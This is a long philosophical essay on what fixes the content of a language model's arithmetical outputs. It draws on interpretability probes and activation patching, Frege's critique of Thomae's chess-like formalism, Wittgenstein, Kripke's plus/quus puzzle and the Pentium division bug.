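# What fixes the content of a language model's arithmetical outputs: applied use or formal rule-following

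## What it is for a model's answer to mean a number

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user types "36 + 59 =", a current model will almost always continue with "95", and the user will take this as a claim about two numbers and their sum. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a sentence is about and what it says about that subject, and a sentence is true or false because of its content. The content of arithmetic was a puzzle long before computers, because nobody can see or touch a number, and a person can apply the rules for written sums while thinking only of the marks on the paper. Language models raise the puzzle in an unusual form because they learned arithmetic from text, without a programmer writing in the rules of addition, and because researchers can record everything that happens inside them while they calculate.

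The natural reading of a finished line such as "36 + 59 = 95" is that it states a truth about numbers. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats "2+2=4" this way, as a sentence that expresses a proposition and is true if the proposition is. On a second reading, the line isn't about numbers. The rules for the signs allow a player to write "95" after "36 + 59 =", much as the rules of chess allow a bishop to move diagonally, and there is nothing more to the line than that. Strictly, making a move is different from saying that it is allowed, and a bishop's move doesn't express anything. On a third reading, the line is a prediction that "95" tends to come next in documents like those the model learned from.

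A model's answer may also mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that marks could in principle mean anything, so a speaker's intentions must settle what they do mean, and that language models have no intentions of the right kind. If an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail in the shape of an English sentence, the ant has said nothing, and a passer-by who reads the sentence supplies its meaning.

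A wrong answer helps distinguish these readings. Suppose the model prints "36 + 59 = 85". If the line is about numbers, it is false. If it is a move in a game, it is illegal rather than false. If it is a forecast about text, it is mistaken only if "85" is not the usual continuation, so it would be correct in a collection of homework by children who forget to carry. If the line means nothing, it cannot be wrong, though a user who relies on it may still lose money.

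The fact that engineers train models to predict text does not establish the forecast reading, though it explains its appeal. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against inferring from "training rewarded prediction" that "prediction is all that the trained system does", which they call the redescription fallacy. The same caution applies to what a model's answers mean, just as a child who gets a sweet for every correct sum is not making statements about sweets.

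### The sentence, the states inside, and the model

Some of the disagreement goes away once one specifies whether the content is supposed to belong to the printed sentence, to the patterns of activity inside the model while it computes, or to the model itself. The last option requires that a model be the sort of thing that can mean ninety-five by "95", or believe that 36 and 59 make 95. A pocket calculator shows how much the answer can differ among the three. Anyone who knows the numerals can read its display, and its designers assigned certain voltages in it to certain digits, but hardly anybody thinks it has beliefs about sums.

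Theories of language models divide along these lines. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 proposal by Lederman and Mahowald that a model's sentences have meaning because they derive from meaningful human text, roughly as a photocopy does. In the simplest version of this view, a sentence can have content even if nothing in the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein, also in 2024, found good reason to think that states inside models represent things, but left open whether those states amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers change with the wording of the question. Chalmers would avoid the word "belief" by using a broader category, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's output has no content unless the model has suitable intentions, and that any beliefs the model has are about the statistics of pieces of text.

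A result about a model's internal states does not apply to the sentences it outputs, or to what it believes, unless some theory connects them.

### How a language model arrives at a sum

Before a model processes text, a separate step splits it into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. Depending on the model, "95" may be one token or two. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

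The probabilities depend on a very large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts. During training, the model gets a stretch of real text with the continuation hidden. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over what is often trillions of words of text. In post-training, a later stage, engineers train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. No one writes in a rule for carrying digits. Whatever procedure a model has for sums developed in the weights because it improved the model's predictions or, later, its answers.

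The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for the "=" sign starts out much the same whatever the sum is, but by the last layer it must contain enough information for the model to give "95" a high probability and "85" a low one. These vectors are the model's activations, or internal activity. If anything inside the model stands for thirty-six, or for a carried 1, it is somewhere in these activations.

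### Probes, patching and circuits

The activations are easy to record but hard to interpret, because they are thousands of unlabelled numbers at every layer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have still traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gets from "36 + 59 =" to "95". Most work of this kind relies on a few basic techniques.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen quantity off a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, gives the plainest form as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Here h is the vector of activations at some layer, W and b are numbers that the researchers fit on examples where they know the right answer, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2B IT, a small model from Google, on 800 three-digit sums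 such as "652+185". It trained probes on 70% of the sums to predict the first digit of the model's own answer, which is 8 in this example if the model adds correctly, and tested them on the rest. A linear probe did badly at all 26 layers. A circular probe, which looks for the digits arranged around a circle, did as well as more flexible ones, so a probe can fail simply because the experimenter assumed the wrong shape.

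A probe's high accuracy shows that information is present in the model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never use.

In adding 36 + 59, for example, the units give 6 + 9 = 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and the tens give 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. In general, if a and b are the digits in a column and c is the incoming carry, the column total is r = a + b + c. One writes the remainder of r on division by 10, and carries 1 if r is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes for these carries in versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as they worked through additions of up to six digits. The probes recovered the carries well, with little difference between layers.

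Dalton then tried to change the carry to see whether the answer would change with it. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found did not control the carry correctly. Dalton tried two more methods on pairs of sums where flipping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method learned which part of the activations to swap between two sums. On 64 test pairs, it gave the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in an early post-training version of the model and 12.5% in the final version. The other method replaced a whole block of activations and never gave the predicted answer in 64 tries. These results don't prove that the carry information is unused. As Dalton points out, the interventions may have been in the wrong place, or the model may not handle carries as the textbook procedure does.

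Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found a similar gap in a simpler task, counting identical items in a row. In six open models, a linear probe could recover the running count at every depth they tried. Yet when they edited that count at the last position of the prompt, the answer stayed the same almost everywhere. Shifting the count across the items' positions, halfway up the layers, did change the answer in three of the six models. The answer apparently did not depend on the copy of the count that was easy to read at the end of the prompt.

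Replacing a block of activity is a form of activation patching, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two landmarks. A researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activity carries something that distinguishes the Louvre from the Colosseum. With sums, one could copy activity from a run on "36 + 52 =" into a run on "36 + 59 =" and see whether the answer changes from 95 to 88.

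Such a test only picks up what differs between the two prompts. Patching between these sums could locate where the model processes 59 differently from 52, but it would miss any part that handles all additions alike. Copying activity from a good run into a spoiled one tests whether that activity is enough to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether the answer needs it. If two parts of the model can each do the job alone, spoiling either one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time could wrongly suggest that neither matters.

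A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Heimersheim and Nanda give a small made-up example, a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single artificial neuron responds to the combination by raising the probability of "Prize". The rest of the network plays no part. Real circuits are much messier, and researchers usually claim that the parts they found are sufficient for the behaviour, but seldom claim that no smaller set would be sufficient.

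### What fixes content, and how to find out what it is

Suppose the experiments show that some pattern of activity tracks the carried 1, and that changing the pattern changes the answer just as a changed carry should. Whether the pattern is *about* a number still depends on what makes anything be about a number, and no experiment on the model settles that directly. The results are evidence in the way that a watermark is evidence that a banknote is genuine, but what makes the note genuine is that the central bank issued it.

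The corresponding question about language belongs to metasemantics, the study of what gives expressions their meanings, whereas semantics is the study of what those meanings are. In Chalmers's example, the claim that "+" means addition is semantic, while a metasemantic claim might be that it means addition because of how a community uses the sign.

Most theories of what a system's internal states represent combine two conditions, which Millière and Buckner set out. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information. Probes test the first condition, and interventions such as patching test the second. But a state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it, and neither test shows when it does. If a nerve cell in a frog fires at flies and sometimes at bees, firing at a bee is a mistake only if the cell's function is to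 detect flies. Theories of content usually base that function on a history of selection, which for an animal is evolution and for a language model could be training.

We can learn more from experiments once a theory has specified an internal state's function. Suppose a model prints 85 for 36 + 59, a probe finds "no carry" in its activity, and editing the activity to "carry" changes the answer to 95. By Millière and Buckner's reasoning, this would be decent evidence that the model had misrepresented the carry, provided that the state's function was to track carries.

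If use fixes content, a patching experiment measures what fixes it. But the experiment shows only that the use condition holds, not that use is the right condition for content. Philosophers disagree about which condition is right; *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists information, function, structural correspondence and downstream use among the rival candidates.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a community whose writings look exactly like English but whose words mean something very different. A model trained on those writings would plausibly end up with the same weights as a model trained on English. Every probe and patch would then give the same result in both models, so looking inside them could not reveal a difference in meaning. Anyone who thinks that a model's words get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text has to say that the two models' outputs differ in content,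 and the evidence for that difference would be about the two communities.

### Borrowed meaning, formal rules, applied use

That last position is the theory of borrowed meaning. People gave "36", "+" and "=" their meanings through long use, and the model's outputs inherit those meanings because the model was trained on text by people who used the signs that way. Mandelkern and Linzen, who argued for a view of this kind in 2024, compare the model to a student who reads on a bad web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano, and what she has read is false (it was Gödel), but when she repeats it she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. If borrowing works for numerals as well, "36 + 59 = 95" is about numbers whether the model produced it by carrying, by recalling a memorised line or by a lucky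 guess.

On the formal-game view, arithmetical signs have no meaning beyond the rules for writing and transforming them, and to master "+" is to handle it as the rules require. Conceptual role semantics is a milder view, on which a sign does have meaning, given by the pattern of inferences it belongs to. A system that goes from "36 + 59" to "95", and from "95 − 59" back to "36", would then have some claim to mean addition and subtraction. Piantadosi and Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. Anyone who bases meaning on rules also has to explain what it takes to follow one. To follow a rule is to act as it requires because of the rule, and a system can produce outputs that happen to agree with a rule without following it.

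The third answer is that a sum has content because of its application outside arithmetic, where people use it to get from some facts about apples, years or metres to others. "36 + 59 =" mentions no situation, but a shopkeeper can use the result to work out that crates of 36 and 59 apples hold 95 apples between them, and a woman born in 1936 can use it to work out that she turns 59 in 1995. A system that only ever exchanged numerals for numerals, and never connected them with a count or a date, would lack that content. The word "use" can hide the difference between this view and the formal one. When Chalmers suggests that a community's use of "+" may be what makes it mean addition, the use could be calculating with the sign or applying the results, and a formalist can accept the first. The logician Gottlob Frege attacked the mathematician Johannes Thomae, who had compared arithmetic to chess,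 over whether arithmetic could do without the second.

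## Thomae's chess comparison and Frege's reply

Thomae and Frege worked closely together at the University of Jena for more than twenty years, until this quarrel soured their relationship. Thomae made the comparison with chess in the opening pages of the second edition (1898) of his textbook on functions of complex numbers. Frege (1903) spent almost fifty pages of the second volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* attacking it, along with a similar theory that Thomae's teacher Eduard Heine had published in 1872.

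### Numerals as pieces

Heine and Thomae wanted a sound account of irrational numbers such as π, which no fraction equals, rather than of sums like 5 + 7. The fractions 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on get closer and closer to π, but defining π as their limit assumes that the limit exists. Heine avoided the assumption by calling certain "tangible signs" numbers, since nobody doubts that signs exist. Thomae said that for the formalist, arithmetic is a game with "empty" signs, whose only content in the game comes from the rules for combining them, much as a chess player gives the pieces properties that determine how they behave in play. On this view, we need to ask only what calculation requires of numbers, not what they are. But Thomae thought arithmetic differed greatly from chess, because the rules of chess are arbitrary, while those of arithmetic let us apply numbers to things we perceive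 and so help us to know nature.

Thomae gave his rules as a list of laws, such as a + b = b + a and a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c. Frege worked out how one would play by them. A position is an equation chalked on a blackboard. A player may replace one group of figures with another whenever one of the starting equations has the two groups on either side of its "=". Frege also noticed that nothing in Thomae's laws distinguishes one numeral from another, so he added rules that let a player write "2" for "1 + 1", "3" for "2 + 1", and so on.

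With these rules, 5 + 7 = 12 is a position that a player can reach. Start from 5 + 7 = 7 + 5, which is an instance of Thomae's first law, and work on the right-hand side:

7 + 5 → 7 + (4 + 1) → 7 + (1 + 4) → (7 + 1) + 4 → 8 + 4

Moves of the same kind lead from 8 + 4 to 9 + 3, 10 + 2 and 11 + 1, and a last move replaces "11 + 1" with "12". The blackboard now shows 5 + 7 = 12. The player needed to recognise shapes and remember which replacements the rules allow, but did not need to know that "5" has anything to do with the fingers of a hand.

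Lawrence (2023), in *Frege, Thomae, and Formalism*, argues that this was never what Thomae had in mind. On his reading, a "sign" for Thomae is a way of representing a mathematical object that keeps only its behaviour under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Thomae's real numbers come from endless sequences of fractions whose terms eventually stay as close together as one likes, and he adds two such sequences term by term:

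(a₁; a₂; a₃; …) + (b₁; b₂; b₃; …) = (a₁ + b₁; a₂ + b₂; a₃ + b₃; …)

A chess player readily treats a lump of wood as a bishop, and could play the same game with plastic pieces or by post. According to Lawrence, Thomae's comparison was mainly meant to show that treating a sequence as a number, odd as it may seem, is a possible and familiar change of view of this kind. It also leaves people free to change back, for instance when they apply arithmetic to lengths.

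Thomae took whole numbers and counting for granted, and introduced addition as a special kind of counting. So he may not have thought that 5 + 7 = 12 is only a move in a game, and he did not clearly hold the broader formal-game view, that signs mean nothing beyond their rules. But Frege attacked that view, and it is the one to test if we want to know whether rules alone could give a sum its content.

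### A position says nothing

Frege uses "thought" to mean what a sentence expresses, which is true or false. He mainly objects that positions in a game don't express thoughts. The black king doesn't designate anything, as the name "Sirius" designates a star, and giving rules for moving it doesn't change that. If numerals are like chess pieces, then "5 + 7 = 12" is just an arrangement of figures and can't be true.

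Frege imagined giving someone the formulas and rules of his own logical system as a puzzle, without explaining what they mean. He conceded that this person might derive one of his theorems just as he had, as computer programs for checking proofs now do. But he argued that the solver would have made a series of moves without drawing any inferences. So he would have said of any player that perfect play isn't the same as understanding.

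Lawrence replies that the objection assumes signs must relate to things as names do, whereas an infinite decimal is more like a code. A simple procedure turns 3.1415… into the sequence (3; 3.1; 3.14; 3.141; …), and calculating with the decimals is a way of calculating with the sequences. Rules can set up a code even if they can't make a sign into a name. Lawrence admits that this reading of Thomae is speculative, but the point about decimals seems right. The explanation works, though, because the fractions in the sequence already have content. The numeral "5" doesn't encode anything more basic in this way, so its content has to come from somewhere else.

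According to McGinn's *Frege and Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (2024), Wittgenstein took Frege to think that a formula is just dead marks until a thought is added to it. Wittgenstein objected that anything we add, such as a mental picture, would be another sign we would have to understand. In the early 1930s he wrote that the meaning of a word is its role in the calculus, and he accepted explaining the word "bishop" by giving the rules for the piece. If he was right, "5" could have a meaning without naming anything, so it matters much less that the black king designates nothing. But this doesn't tell us which kind of role is enough to give a sign meaning.

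### Arbitrary rules, and rules about the game

Frege argues that if the signs mean nothing, any rule is as good as any other so long as the rules don't conflict. We could let players write "2" for "3 − 5", just as they do for "5 − 3". He also derives "3 = 4" from rules very close to Thomae's. Suppose a player may write a in place of (a × b) ÷ b. Then (3 × 0) ÷ 0 gives 3, and since 3 × 0 gives 0, the player can write 0 ÷ 0 = 3. Doing the same with 4 gives 0 ÷ 0 = 4, and so 3 = 4. Someone who thinks numerals stand for numbers will reject this as false, but a player of the game can object only if there is a rule against writing "3 = 4".

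Thomae said that the rules of arithmetic aren't arbitrary, since they help us to know nature. Frege replied that this reason lies outside the game. He is right, but this proves less than he wants. Football's rule-makers may change the offside rule to make matches more exciting, but "offside" doesn't come to mean anything about excitement. Similarly, a formalist can say that we chose the rules of arithmetic because they are useful for apples and planets, and still deny that "5 + 7 = 12" is about anything. But the formalist must admit that nothing within the game explains why we write "12" for "5 + 7" and not "13".

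Frege next accuses Thomae of confusing the game of arithmetic with its theory, because Thomae writes the rules of the game with the same equations that serve as positions in it. In chess, the fact that a bishop starting on a white square can never reach a black one belongs to the theory, which people state in words. No arrangement of pieces expresses it. If we keep game and theory apart in arithmetic too, "5 + 7 = 12" as a position expresses nothing. The theory contains the true statement that players may write "12" for "5 + 7", but that statement is about the figures and what one may do with them.

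Present-day formalists can accept the distinction and build on it. Landsman and Singh (2025), in *Is mathematics like a game?*, hold that a theorem is neither true nor false, but that the claim that it follows from certain axioms by certain rules can be true. Mathematicians who disagree about everything else can agree about that claim. This position is consistent, but it doesn't fit the shopkeeper very well, because when she relies on 5 + 7 = 12 to fill an order, she doesn't seem to be relying on a fact about an axiom system.

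The theory of the game also poses a problem for the formalist, because it needs numbers of its own. Frege points out that when Thomae talks about the nth term of a sequence, his "n" stands for a number, not a figure on the blackboard. Similarly, a chess writer who says White can force mate in five moves has counted the moves. If the formalist explains "5" through rules and then uses "five" to describe the game, we can ask what "five" means in that description.

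Another of Frege's objections probably doesn't apply to Thomae. Frege insists that there will only ever be finitely many chalk figures, so an endless sequence of them is as impossible as an endless row of houses. This is a fair objection to Heine's "tangible signs", if we take the phrase literally. But if Lawrence is right, Thomae's signs were not chalk marks. Thomae also distrusted completed infinities, and on Lawrence's account he defined a sum by a rule for finding the nth term of the result, for any n. Nobody has to carry out the rule for every n.

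### Why can't we apply a chess position?

Frege's most important argument about the content of sums is in §91 of his book. He says we can apply equations, for example to work out a distance, but can't apply a chess position because it expresses no thought. An equation would hardly be useful if it were only a group of figures to turn into another group, so he infers that equations must express thoughts. He concludes that applicability alone raises arithmetic "from a game to the rank of a science".

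Some readers see this sentence as an early form of the argument, made famous by W. V. Quine, that we should believe in mathematical objects because science can't do without them. *Frege, Indispensability, and the Compatibilist Heresy* (2015) argues that it isn't a version of Quine's argument, though it makes such arguments easier to accept. At any rate, Frege infers from the application of equations that they have content.

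The weak step is the claim that we can apply only what expresses a thought. A merchant can work out a total on an abacus, even though the beads don't express thoughts. She needs to know how to convert crates to beads and back, but this knowledge could be separate from her skill in sliding the beads. Landsman and Singh hold a similar view of mathematics in general. They think scientists use inferences within a mathematical model in place of inferences about nature, although the pure mathematics doesn't refer to anything. Thomae's view also allows for this. He held that numbers have more than a formal meaning when they are "named", as in "three apples", and that calculating in analysis doesn't need this extra meaning.

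In §92 Frege asks who should explain the connection between the formulas and their applications. The formalist leaves the job to geometers, physicists and astronomers, who don't want it. It would be a strange job for any one of them, because the same number can be a ratio of lengths, of times or of masses. If there is a single general explanation of why arithmetic works for all of these, those who study arithmetic are the obvious people to give it. This seems a better argument than the one in §91. Frege can grant that somebody could play arithmetic as a game and that others could find the results useful, and still object that arithmetic would then be missing something general about numbers.

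### Five Fs and seven Gs

For whole numbers we can say exactly what the missing part is. Suppose there are exactly five apples in a bowl and exactly seven pears, and nothing in the bowl is both an apple and a pear. Then exactly twelve things in the bowl are apples or pears. Nothing in this depends on fruit. Let F and G be any two descriptions, write "∃₅x Fx" for "there are exactly five Fs", and the general inference is:

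(∃₅x Fx ∧ ∃₇x Gx ∧ ¬∃x(Fx ∧ Gx)) → ∃₁₂x(Fx ∨ Gx)

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (allowing both), ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". "∃x" on its own means "there is at least one thing x such that". So the formula means that if there are exactly five Fs and exactly seven Gs, and nothing is both F and G, then exactly twelve things are F or G. The third condition is needed because things that are both would be counted twice. If five people in a room speak French and seven speak German, there may be only seven people who speak either, because the French speakers may all know German too.

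The small numerals in the formula are only abbreviations. We can define them one after another:

∃₀x Fx means ¬∃x Fx

∃ₙ₊₁x Fx means ∃x(Fx ∧ ∃ₙy(Fy ∧ y ≠ x))

There are exactly zero Fs if nothing is F. There is exactly one F if something is F and there are exactly zero Fs besides it. There are exactly two if something is F and there is exactly one F besides it, and so on. If we write everything out this way, the numerals disappear, leaving a long formula that contains only "and", "or", "not", "if", "there is" and "is the same thing as", and that we can prove using logic alone.

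This formula isn't quite the equation 5 + 7 = 12, in which "5" appears to be the name of something. Frege did think that numbers are objects and that numerals name them. To get from one to the other we need a link such as

#F = 5 ↔ ∃₅x Fx

where "#F" means "the number of Fs" and ↔ means "if and only if". With a link like this for each numeral, the equation becomes a licence. Anyone who accepts it, and has counted the apples and the pears, may conclude that there are twelve pieces of fruit without counting again.

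The licence also explains the moves on the blackboard. The player's step from 7 + 5 to 8 + 4 matches moving one of the five apples to the seven pears. The groups now have eight and four members, and the total is the same because no fruit has entered or left the bowl. At 11 + 1, one apple is left, and moving it makes a single group of twelve. So we do have a reason for writing "12" and not "13". A player who writes "13" has broken a rule, but a shopkeeper who accepts 5 + 7 = 13 will go from three true premises to a false conclusion, and will find this out when she counts the fruit. Frege says in §91 that if equations have a sense, the rules must lead only from truths to truths. For 5 + 7, this means that the shopkeeper's inference from true premises must give the true total.

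Five litres of water and seven litres of alcohol make less than twelve litres of mixture. This doesn't refute 5 + 7 = 12, because neither the equation nor the inference is about what happens when things are physically combined.

### Frege's constraint

Many philosophers now take from Frege the demand, known as Frege's constraint, that an account of numbers explain their application. In the standard formulation, which Crispin Wright gave in 2000 and Panza and Sereni quote in *Frege's Constraint and the Nature of Frege's Foundational Program* (2018), a good foundation for a mathematical theory must "somehow build its applications, actual and potential, into its core" through the content it gives to the theory's statements. Panza and Sereni think that Frege wanted something more specific. On their reading, he had independent reasons to think that numbers are objects, and he held that only objects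 whose nature explains how we apply arithmetic could be the numbers.

The constraint doesn't make arithmetic about any particular kind of object, such as apples. Michael Dummett said that a definition of the natural numbers should show how we can use a number to say how many matches are in a box, even though number theory has nothing to do with matches. The link between "#F = 5" and "there are exactly five Fs" does this, because it holds for things of any kind.

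We can also define the natural numbers by starting with 0 and an operation, s, that takes each number to the next. Two rules then define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + s(b) = s(a + b). These rules give all the right sums, and we can then prove that the numbers are suitable for counting. Frege objected to a similar order of explanation in Georg Cantor's theory of the real numbers, which brings in measurement only after the definition. A defender of this order can answer that a theorem about counting explains counting perfectly well. Their real disagreement is about whether someone who knew the two rules but had never counted anything would already fully understand "5 + 7 = 12".

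Wright thought the constraint reasonable, roughly, only for branches of mathematics whose concepts we can teach by explaining how to apply them. The natural numbers meet this condition, since children can learn what "five" means by counting things. The real numbers meet it much less clearly. No measurement could show that the diagonal of a square tile is exactly √2 times as long as its side rather than some fraction very close to √2, so practice in measuring doesn't seem to give anyone the whole idea of a real number. Panza and Sereni agree that the constraint, understood as a demand about meaning, suits the natural numbers but not the reals, though their reasons only partly match Wright's. Adding small whole numbers is therefore about the best case for Frege's constraint.

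### Two senses of "use"

Wittgenstein kept something from each side of the dispute. He wrote that the meaning of a word is its role in the calculus, but then raised a doubt that McGinn treats as a turning point. Wittgenstein said he might know exactly how people use a word and still not know whether they were playing a game or observing a form of etiquette. He would not yet see how the word "meshes with their life".

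About ten years later Wittgenstein applied the thought to mathematics. In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he says that the signs of mathematics must also have a use in civilian dress, outside mathematics, and that this use makes the game with signs into mathematics. Similarly, a person who changes one arrangement of chairs into another, however strict the rules, isn't drawing a logical inference unless the arrangements have some further function in language. This is very close to Frege's §91. But Frege thought we can apply equations because they express thoughts, whereas Wittgenstein thought the use outside mathematics is part of what gives the signs their meaning.

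"Meaning is use" can express two different views of arithmetic, depending on whether the use is calculation, which derives numerals from other numerals, or application, which derives facts about apples or dates from other facts about them. Wittgenstein's remark requires application as well as calculation.

The choice affects which numbers a sum is about. Suppose that a pupil learns only to add numerals, and adds them perfectly. We would naturally say that her "5" stands for five, but her sums are also true if each numeral stands for twice the usual number. Then "5" means ten, "7" means fourteen and "12" means twenty-four, and "5 + 7 = 12" is true because 10 + 14 = 24. In general, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Teaching her multiplication doesn't rule this out. "5 × 7 = 35" would be false if "×" meant multiplication, since 10 × 14 is 140 and "35" means seventy, but it is true if "×" means "multiply and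 then halve". Learning to count would rule it out, at least for small numbers. If she says "5" when there are five eggs and "10" when there are ten, we have a good reason to say that her "5" means five. Someone who cares only about calculation could reply that being five is just having a certain place in the pattern, and that the doubled numbers have the same pattern. This is a respectable view, but it gives up the idea that her sums were about five and not ten before she learned to count.

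Application can't account for all of arithmetic's meaning either. Nobody has ever applied most sums of two forty-digit numbers, and we don't usually think they are meaningless for that reason. It is more natural to say that counting gives the small numerals their meaning and that the rules of calculation extend it to the rest. Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein a doubt about whether anything we have done so far settles what those rules require in new cases.

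A use-based account that combines calculation and application should also require a connection between them. Imagine a clerk who adds numerals and counts eggs without mistakes but never connects the two. She counts five eggs in one box and seven in another, writes 5 + 7 = 12 if we ask her to, and then counts all the eggs from the beginning to find out how many there are. She can't make the inference about Fs and Gs that Frege thought made arithmetic more than a game. A language model's correct answers to bare sums like "5 + 7 =" are evidence about calculation only. To test for the connection, we would have to see whether the model also relies on what it does with bare sums when it answers questions about eggs or dates.

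## Plus or quus: Kripke's sceptic and sums longer than those in training

Each person has added only finitely many pairs of numbers, so there are always sums they have never done. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke used this fact to argue that nothing makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". He found the argument in Wittgenstein's later writings, though he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of how he put it.

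Suppose that Anna has never added a number as large as 57. (The real limit for most adults is higher, but the argument works with any limit.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this answer may not fit what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she has always meant a different operation, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

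x quus y = 5, otherwise

In that case she ought to answer 5. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what fact about Anna makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus by her word.

Anna's past answers can't settle whether she meant plus or quus, because the two agree on all of them. She might say that she was following a general method of counting out 68 marbles, counting out 57 more, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more things in it. Then the answer is 5. Anna has never counted a heap like that either. So the use of sums in counting, which Frege thought raised arithmetic above a game, doesn't answer the sceptic by itself. The column method from school doesn't either,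 since Anna has applied its instructions only finitely often.

Frege would have said that Anna grasps the sense of "plus", and that this sense fixes the answer for every pair of numbers. Kripke was willing to suppose that such senses exist, but he asked what in Anna's finite mind determines that she grasps the sense of "plus" rather than the sense of "quus".

Kripke imagines a being who knows everything Anna has ever done and everything that has gone through her mind, and claims that even this being wouldn't find a fact about what she meant. More evidence therefore wouldn't help, which makes his problem different from the problem of induction. There will be a fact tomorrow about whether bread nourishes us, whereas the sceptic says there is no fact about what Anna meant.

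### What Anna would have said

It seems natural to reply that Anna would have answered 125 if someone had asked her last week. This was true of her then, just as it is true of a glass on a shelf that it would break if it fell. Philosophers call such tendencies dispositions. On the dispositional theory, Anna meant plus because she was disposed to answer with the sum.

One of Kripke's three objections is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Anna would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. Her dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers that long. Appealing to what she would say with unlimited memory and time doesn't help, because nobody knows what a person with a vastly larger brain would say. If we stipulate that she would keep following the rule she now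 means, we assume what the theory was supposed to explain.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Anna tends to forget to carry, and would answer 85 if asked for 36 + 59. If Anna's "plus" means whichever function matches her dispositions, then 85 is the correct value of that function, and she hasn't made a mistake. We could set aside the dispositions that lead to errors, but we can't identify them without already knowing which function she means.

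The third objection is about normativity. If Anna means plus, then 125 is the answer she *should* give, whether or not she gives it. A disposition settles only what she will do. A defender of dispositions can reply that "should" here means only that 125 is correct, and that any theory that picks out the right function will also pick out the correct answers. If this reply works, the third objection adds little to the other two, but finitude and error still make it hard for the theory to pick out the right function.

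### The Pentium's five bad cells

A machine may be in no better position than Anna, even if its construction determines what it does. Kripke pointed out that real machines also break, and that whether a melted wire is a malfunction depends on what the designer wanted, since a designer could have planned for the wire to melt.

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, is a cleaner example because it gave wrong answers without breaking down. In 1994 a mathematician named Nicely found that three Pentium computers got 1/824633702441 wrong, while his older computers got it right. The chip also gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, when the correct answer is about 1.33382.

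Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the method that the chip used. It resembles school long division, in which one picks a digit of the answer, subtracts that many times the divisor, shifts the remainder one place and repeats. The Pentium worked in base 4 and used the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Negative digits let it correct a choice that was slightly too high, much as one could write 29 as three tens and minus one unit. If d is the divisor, pₖ the remainder at step k and qₖ the digit chosen, the next remainder is

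pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd)

and its size must never exceed 8/3 of d. The limit comes from the digits. If every remaining digit is 2, together they contribute 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so they can't make up for anything larger.

The chip used a table with 2,048 cells to choose each digit. Five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0. When the remainder was just under the limit and the chip read one of these cells, it subtracted nothing. The next remainder was then nearly four times too large, and later digits could not correct the answer.

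*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the Pentium's division table from the transistors on the chip, puts the error rate at about one in 9 billion random divisions. The same pair of numbers always gave the same wrong answer, so the chip perfectly computed a definite function, which we can call quivision. Quivision agrees with division for nearly all pairs of numbers, and for the rest its value is whatever the faulty table produces. The sceptic's question is whether the Pentium was dividing wrongly or quividing correctly.

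If the Intel chip's dispositions fix what it was computing, it was correctly "quividing", an operation defined by the answers the chip was disposed to give. Hardly anyone would accept this, and Intel, after first calling the problem minor, spent $475 million on replacing chips. The obvious reason to say the chip divided wrongly is that Intel designed and sold it to divide, and a 1985 engineering standard required its answers to be accurate to the last binary digit. These facts are about people and their purposes rather than the chip's circuitry.

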